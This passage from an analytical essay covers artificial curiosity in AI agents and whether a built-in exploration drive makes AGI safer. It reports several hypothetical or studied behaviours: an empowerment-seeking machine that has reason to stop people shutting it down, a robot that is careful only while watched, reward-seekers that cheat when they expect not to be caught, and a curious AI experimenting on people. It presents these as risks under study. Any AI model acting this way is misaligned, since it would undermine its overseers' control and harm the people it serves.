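Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, think researchers should stop calling such agents curious. A language model's internal settings usually stay fixed while it works. Asking it for many different answers, or giving it more to read, changes what comes out but leaves the model as it was. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose early curious agents learned as they explored, is one of the paper's authors. They propose five conditions for a curious agent:

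1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have dropped out of its context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take in at once.
5. It decides for itself what to investigate.

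The first four are enough for an agent that investigates a subject someone has given it. The fifth applies when nobody has.

The paper's example is an agent studying a new material. If the agent only samples, it generates a variety of hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and adds the failures to its context. A curious agent keeps several competing hypotheses and uses each one to predict the result of every possible experiment. It then runs the most informative experiment and revises its hypotheses before choosing the next experiment.

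Suppose four explanations for why the material cracks are equally likely. If two predict that it will crack when heated and two predict that it won't, heating it provides 1 bit of information. If only one of the four predicts a crack when the material is cooled, cooling it provides about 0.81 bits. If all four predict that a hammer will crack it, hitting it provides none. The curious agent would heat the material first, while the other agent might start with the hammer.

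The best reply to this argument is that learning within the context window is real learning. A model's predictions improve as it reads about the results of its own actions, even though its settings stay the same. The marble learner's formula never changed either, but its predictions got better with every bag. Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this. They say learning in context can meet the first two conditions, but by itself fails the third, because the model isn't choosing actions for what it will learn, and the fourth, because the improvement disappears with the text. They see Elmoznino and colleagues' method of rewarding an agent for what an in-context learner gains as a step towards meeting the third.

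The fourth condition looks the easier to meet, because Amayuelas and colleagues allow the improvement to be stored anywhere in the system, and many agents keep files. The researchers suggest clearing an agent's context, with its stored notes either kept or removed, and checking whether its predictions are still accurate. The simulated island study did something similar by erasing a discovery from one agent's notes. But notes may preserve only part of what an agent has learned, which would help explain why Astra scored 62.7% with notes and 99.9% when it also kept its reasoning.

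The real disagreement is over the third condition. Like the curious agent with the new material, Frieder's agent chooses actions to test its guesses, but it does so to win, and an agent could do that without caring about knowledge that has no use in the game. Amayuelas and colleagues propose offering an agent several actions that are about equally good for its task and seeing whether it prefers the most informative one. They add that this preference should vanish when researchers switch off the agent's intrinsic reward, but that check can't be applied directly to a language model with no separate reward to switch off. For such models, they say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, which is a more cautious claim than their paper's title.

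They also name systems that already meet the first four conditions. In WorldLLM, a language model keeps a set of hypotheses in ordinary language about how an environment works, revises them as results come in, and favors actions whose results the hypotheses predict poorly. The model's settings don't change during this process. So a language model can be part of a curious agent if somebody builds the other parts.

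### Lending human judgement to an explorer

A designer could also keep the exploring agent and use a language model to direct it. Learning progress alone doesn't distinguish worthwhile tasks from dull ones, since an agent can keep improving at endless trivial variations. OMNI ("open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness") therefore uses a language model to predict which of the learnable tasks a person would find interesting. In 2023, Yuqing Du and colleagues had a language model suggest goals that made sense in an agent's current situation, and rewarded the agent for reaching them. Some of the children who played Crafter suggested goals to themselves out loud.

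These methods assume that language models have learned what people find interesting. Molinaro and colleagues point out that nobody had tested this by comparing the goals that models and people choose as they learn, and their own results are not encouraging. But they measured what models chose to do, and a model that brews the same potion 140 times might still rate a different potion as more interesting if asked. The results therefore don't rule out using models to judge what is interesting.

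Curiosity bonuses in training for reasoning work differently, because the language model is the learner. Amayuelas and colleagues describe a method called Curiosity-Driven Exploration, which gives a model extra reward for answers with high perplexity, meaning answers to which the model itself assigned low probability. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per word in bits, so an answer whose words averaged 3 bits each would have a perplexity of 8. The bonus can stop a model from settling too early on one way of solving problems. But the surprise comes from the model's own writing rather than from the world, so a model could earn the bonus with strange sentences that taught it nothing, like Belikov's robot filling its notebook with random symbols. The reward for correct answers limits this, since nonsense seldom solves the problem.

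A language model might also replace the drive to attend to people that Steven Byrnes suspects a curious machine would need. It could direct an agent in a simulated home to ignore the screen running Rule 110 and see what the resident is reaching for. The agent's world model learns only from the experience it receives, so it would learn the same things whether a built-in face detector or a language model's advice sent the agent to the resident. For gathering experience, imitating the results of human drives may therefore work as well as having the drives.

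A language model is likely to be worst at imitating the youngest explorers. Adults asked to list interesting activities would probably not think of cabinet doors, which occupy toddlers as much as toys do. The model's advice comes mostly from what adults and older children have written, so it might suggest activities that make sense only to an agent that already has the everyday biases. It would also have little relevant text to draw on in a world unlike any that people have described. A drive such as information gain could still guide the agent there, because it depends on the agent's own uncertainty. This is a reason to combine a language model with such a drive, as OMNI does with learning progress.

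Using a language model only to choose goals also makes for a cleaner experiment than letting it explore for itself. If a separate network with no prior knowledge does the exploring, its expectations can't have come from training on text. Researchers could give one such network goals from a language model and an identical network a built-in reward for faces and speech, then test which object each expects a speaker to call a "dax".

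## Would a built-in drive to explore make an AGI safer or more dangerous?

If the proposal worked, a machine that started with little more than a drive to explore would come to expect what people expect of cups, words and one another. Some think this would make the machine safer because of what it would have learned, while those who think it would be more dangerous mostly point to the drive, which might persist after the learning was done.

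### From shared expectations to safer behaviour

The hopeful argument has four steps:

1. A machine with the everyday biases generalises from examples roughly as people do.
2. Learners that generalise alike have many of the same concepts, or at least concepts that translate into one another.
3. A machine with those concepts can take an instruction as the speaker meant it.
4. People can predict what the machine will do in a new situation by asking how the situation looks to them.

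The fourth step matters most to anyone who has to test a machine. Suppose a household robot carries a thousand plates without breaking one, and every plate is white. Both "carry breakable things gently" and "carry white things gently" fit this record. A tester would probably never think of the second rule, so they wouldn't try the robot on a blue glass. If the robot has the tester's biases, skipping that test does no harm, because the robot wouldn't have settled on the second rule either.

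The evidence for the second step is mixed, since different networks seem to group similar things in only roughly the same way. The third step may not need an exploration drive, because language models already learn from text much of what people mean by "clear the table". The fourth step leaves out the robot's aims. A robot could share all the tester's expectations about plates and still follow the rule "carry breakable things gently while the owner is watching", which also fits the thousand plates.

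### Understanding people without caring about them

Steven Byrnes thinks designers would have to build concern for people into a machine separately from the ability to learn. He sorts the innate drives they could install into three groups. The first contains whatever general intelligence requires, such as curiosity. The second contains the rest of human nature, including the social instincts behind sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness. The third contains drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase the balance of a particular bank account.

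His main evidence that intelligence doesn't require social instincts comes from people he calls high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known well. They understood language, science and the world around them, and they made elaborate plans that worked. Such people can correctly answer questions about what is honourable or just, but the answers don't motivate them. A machine with the same abilities would count as an AGI, so an AGI could presumably also lack any motivation to be honourable or just.

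Two acquaintances are a small sample, and Byrnes acknowledges that such people have some social instincts, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. The argument also doesn't rule out that a machine raised among people might pick up some sympathy anyway. Byrnes doubts it, because he thinks a reason to act must ultimately appeal to something the agent already finds motivating. If the only reason someone is given for putting pebbles in her ears is that there are none in them, she won't do it. Appeals to fairness would likewise have no effect on a machine without social drives.

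Byrnes expects developers to build the first group of drives and neglect the second, because nobody yet knows how the brain produces sympathy and a machine can be useful without it. They would then add whatever drive suited their purpose. A drive to increase a bank balance would work well until the machine could borrow money or break into the bank's website. A drive to do what a supervisor wants sounds much better, but he says nobody knows how to write one. The machine's concept of what the supervisor wants would be somewhere in a world model it had learned for itself, without labels. Humanlike learning would help a little, because the machine would at least have a suitable concept to look for.

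### Giving people more control

Jacob Cannell thinks the task is easier. If a general drive for empowerment explains most of what people want, including knowledge, status and much of what they find fun, designers don't have to list human values. They can build an AI that tries to empower people and let people decide how to use that power. But Cannell doesn't think this drive explains altruism, so even his account gives no reason to expect that a machine with only general drives would care about anyone.

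In his design, the machine uses its world model to predict where each plan leads, finds the agents in that future and scores the plan by how much control they would have. An altruistic machine could run much the same program as a selfish one, but it would score the control of the people it found instead of its own.

The selfish version directly rewards a machine for acquiring power, which other people's choices can reduce. Suppose a machine turns a light on or off, and a child then flips the switch again half the time at random. The machine's choice no longer affects whether the light ends up on, so its empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0. The machine would have a reason to keep the child out of the room, and a similar reason to prevent anyone from shutting the machine down.

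Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues tested something close to the altruistic version in a simple grid world. They rewarded an assistant for how many places another agent could reach, without telling it what that agent wanted. The assistant opened a door for the other agent and, when it planned far enough ahead, got out of the way so the agent could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. When it planned only a short way ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because the other agent would have had fewer options for a while after entering.

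People often choose to have fewer options, as when they spend their savings on a holiday or tie themselves to a tree in protest. Yuqing Du and colleagues built a copilot program for a game in which people land a simulated spacecraft. When they gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, the copilot tended to take over and hover, because a craft in the air can move to more places than one on the ground.

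Byrnes worries that an AI of this kind would want him to accumulate resources and never spend them, and might try to change him into someone who wanted the same. Cannell replies that a highly capable AI would find it easier to create wealth for people than to change them. He also suggests using learned human values for short-term choices and empowerment for the long term. That would probably stop the hovering, but the idea would lose some of its attractive simplicity, because someone has to decide where the long term begins.

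Such an AI would also be hard to test. Cannell acknowledges that selfish and altruistic machines would behave alike at first, because both would start by gaining the knowledge and resources they needed for their other goals.

### Curiosity as a means and as an end

A machine that values discovery for its own sake has a reason to keep exploring even when exploring is no longer useful, unlike a machine that explores only because it is useful. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, the alignment researcher Nate Soares argues that people confuse three things: curiosity as something they enjoy and value, curiosity as a drive that evolution gave them, and the behaviour that helps them find things out. A capable AI would need the behaviour but wouldn't necessarily value curiosity. Similarly, a robot that fetches coffee has to avoid being hit by a truck, but it can do so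 without fearing death, because being wrecked would stop it from fetching the coffee.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how a machine could explore without a drive to do so. It could calculate the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do by finding something out before it acts:

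value of information = E[value of the best choice after finding out] − value of the best choice now

Suppose a machine making tea has two unlabelled tins, one of which holds the tea. Choosing the right tin is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth 0. A guess is worth 0.5 on average, and a choice made after looking is worth 1, so looking is worth 0.5. The colour of a ball in a sealed box is worth nothing to this machine, because none of its choices depends on it. A reward for information gain would give the machine 1 bit for finding out either which tin holds the tea or what colour the ball is.

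*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues that a machine could learn from past experience which kinds of oddity are worth investigating. This is its reply to the obvious objection that discoveries often turn out to be useful in ways nobody could have calculated, as when someone digs at an odd patch of soil just to see what is there and finds buried treasure. The machine might adopt a policy of always investigating strange squawks from the bathroom, and of checking discoloured soil when that took little effort.

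This seems right for a machine with plenty of experience to consult, but one that has just started has none. A commenter on Soares's essay therefore expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives. Byrnes expects this too, but thinks designers could probably switch the drive off after early training.

### Would a trained machine keep the drive?

Switching off the reward for exploring might not switch off the motive to explore. Rewards during training shape a machine's policy, and the policy remains when the rewards stop. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes that training favours a motive to the extent that the motive leads to behaviour that gets it selected. If training stopped altogether, nothing would remove the motive to explore. If training continued with rewards only for useful work, the motive should survive as long as it helped with the work and shrink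 if it wasted much time.

The motive that survived might not look much like human curiosity. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* suggests that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what to investigate.

A sufficiently capable AI might also change itself, and *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* suggests that it might replace an inefficient curiosity drive with a calculation of the value of information. But the essay also argues that an AI that wanted only to make titanium cubes would refuse to start valuing happiness instead, because it would then make fewer cubes. By that reasoning, an AI would willingly give up its curiosity drive only if it valued discovery as a means to other goals rather than for its own sake.

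Researchers could use the curiosity test that Amayuelas and colleagues proposed to look for a leftover motive to explore. If an agent still preferred the most informative action after researchers switched off its intrinsic reward, that would suggest it had come to value exploring for its own sake.

Removing the drive to explore wouldn't necessarily make machines cautious. According to another reply to Soares, a kitten has to play because it can't inherit an adult cat's skills, while a robot cat could start with a copy of a trained network. Many such robots could explore by each acting on a different theory of the world and sharing the results. None of them would seem curious, but some would keep acting on a wrong theory until it destroyed them.

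### The danger of trying everything

An agent playing an Atari game can die thousands of times and keep learning, because the game restarts. Much of reinforcement learning theory similarly assumes that an agent can always recover from its mistakes. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens without that assumption.

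They considered agents that are certain to end up acting as well as possible. Let *V* be the discounted reward an agent can expect under its own policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *V\** be what the best policy could expect from the same position. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent is one for which

*V\** − *V* → 0

in every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This standard is lower than it sounds, because it measures the best policy from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent that has fallen into a pit can meet it by doing as well as anyone could at the bottom of a pit.

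Cohen and colleagues proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, be destroyed or incapacitated. Suppose it has pressed a red button ten times and gained nothing. Its observations still fit a world where the next press brings the maximum reward forever. The agent has to do well in that world too, so it must eventually press again. The same reasoning applies after the eleventh press. It also applies to any other course of action a computer could specify, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

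If each press has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving *n* presses is at most

(1 − ε)*ⁿ*

When ε is 1%, the chance that the event hasn't happened is about 37% after 100 presses and 0.004% after 1,000. The agent can avoid it indefinitely only by losing the opportunity to cause it, for instance because it can no longer reach the button. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation because, they argue, an advanced agent with no means of destroying itself has lost much of its ability to do anything. The proof also applies to events other than the agent's own destruction, so an agent that keeps having a real chance to burn the house down will eventually do so.

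The proof's one assumption about the true world, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", is that no course of action leads to rewards that stay close to the maximum forever. An agent that found such a course could stop looking for anything better. The theorem also applies only to agents that are guaranteed to do well in every computable world. No neural network has that guarantee, and adding an exploration drive doesn't supply it, so the theorem doesn't predict that a curious household robot will destroy itself. It shows that designers can't keep the guarantee and remove the danger just by choosing a better formula for exploration. Two of the three agents that Cohen and colleagues review explore by seeking information gain, and the result applies to both.

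An agent that weighs the odds can decide to stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never give a reward. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. There is a 25% chance that the second action gives 1 from the start, so trying it once at the beginning is worth 0.5875, which is better than 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent sticks with the safe action, although it might be missing something better. An exploration drive gives the agent an extra reason to keep trying, which is useful in a game but risky in a kitchen with a gas stove.

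Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor, who could be a person, choose its action when the expected information gain from exploring is high. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and almost never asks for help. In a simple simulated world with irreversible mistakes, it outperformed both a weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. But Mentee is an idealised program that considers every computable world, and it explores only as safely as its mentor does. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a short post about the paper, Cohen writes, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would leave exploration to a person or something else that people trust.

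Parents use a less strict method, letting a toddler choose what to do and stepping in when she reaches for the stove. Cohen and colleagues think this method is better if the mentor can recognise danger as it arises. They doubt that a mentor always could, because a machine might come up with complicated plans that no person would try or recognise as dangerous.

### Varied experience and reward-seeking

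Under the exploration proposal, a machine would learn in a rich and varied world, because it is most likely to develop humanlike expectations there. It may also learn from that variety to think about its reward.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking. A program hacks its reward when it scores highly by doing something its designers didn't intend, as the boat program did by circling the lagoon. It seeks reward when it works out what would score highly and does that. The boat program had no concept of reward, so it wasn't seeking it. A reward-seeker can also behave well. For example, it might avoid cheating on a programming test because it expects the graders to notice. The worry is that it might cheat if it expected not to be caught.

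In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. For example, a program that divides 10,000 practice runs among ten games gets 1,000 runs at each and can learn every game's tricks. If it plays 10,000 games once each, it has only one chance to practise each game's tricks, but it can practise working out what earns points every time. In the simpler model described in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can similarly make reward-seeking dominant, even when it is very rare at first.

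Tests for reward-seeking in real models have had mixed results. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of one OpenAI model, taken from different stages of training, that the grader rewarded one thing while users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

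These were language models trained on tasks, so the results may not apply to an agent with an exploration drive. If they do, designers will face an awkward choice, because variety also helps agents generalise, as Hill and colleagues found when they taught "not" with more objects. A curious machine that sought its reward would also be seeking a high score on a formula for surprise or information gain. It might get that score more easily by making up endless puzzles for itself than by studying the world.

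### Would a curious AI find people too interesting to harm?

In 2023, the year he launched the company xAI, Elon Musk proposed that the safest AI would be a maximally curious one. He argued that it would want to understand the universe and would spare humanity because the universe is more interesting with people in it.

Soares replies that keeping people around isn't the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. Even if people are interesting, a drive to learn as much as possible would favour any other use of the same land and energy that taught the machine more. The best defence of Musk's idea is that most subjects yield less the longer one studies them, so the machine would keep returning to people as it learned less from other subjects. But it might need only a few people for that, or good records.

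The outcome would also depend on the formula used to define curiosity. A machine that sought surprise might prefer television static to people. One that sought information gain would find people rewarding only until it understood them, much as the agent in the room lost interest in the box once it had seen the ball. If the AI explored only as a means to another goal, it could lose interest sooner. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* gives the example of a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It spends a million years and a galaxy's resources trying recipes, then keeps making the best one forever.

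Even a lasting interest in people might not be good for them. Experiments can reveal causes that observation misses, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a machine to explore. A machine that wanted to know how people respond to hunger could learn more by withholding food from some of them than by waiting for a famine. Designers could try to prevent this by making the machine curious only about what people do when it leaves them alone. They would then have to define what counts as leaving people alone and find a way to make the machine want to follow that definition.
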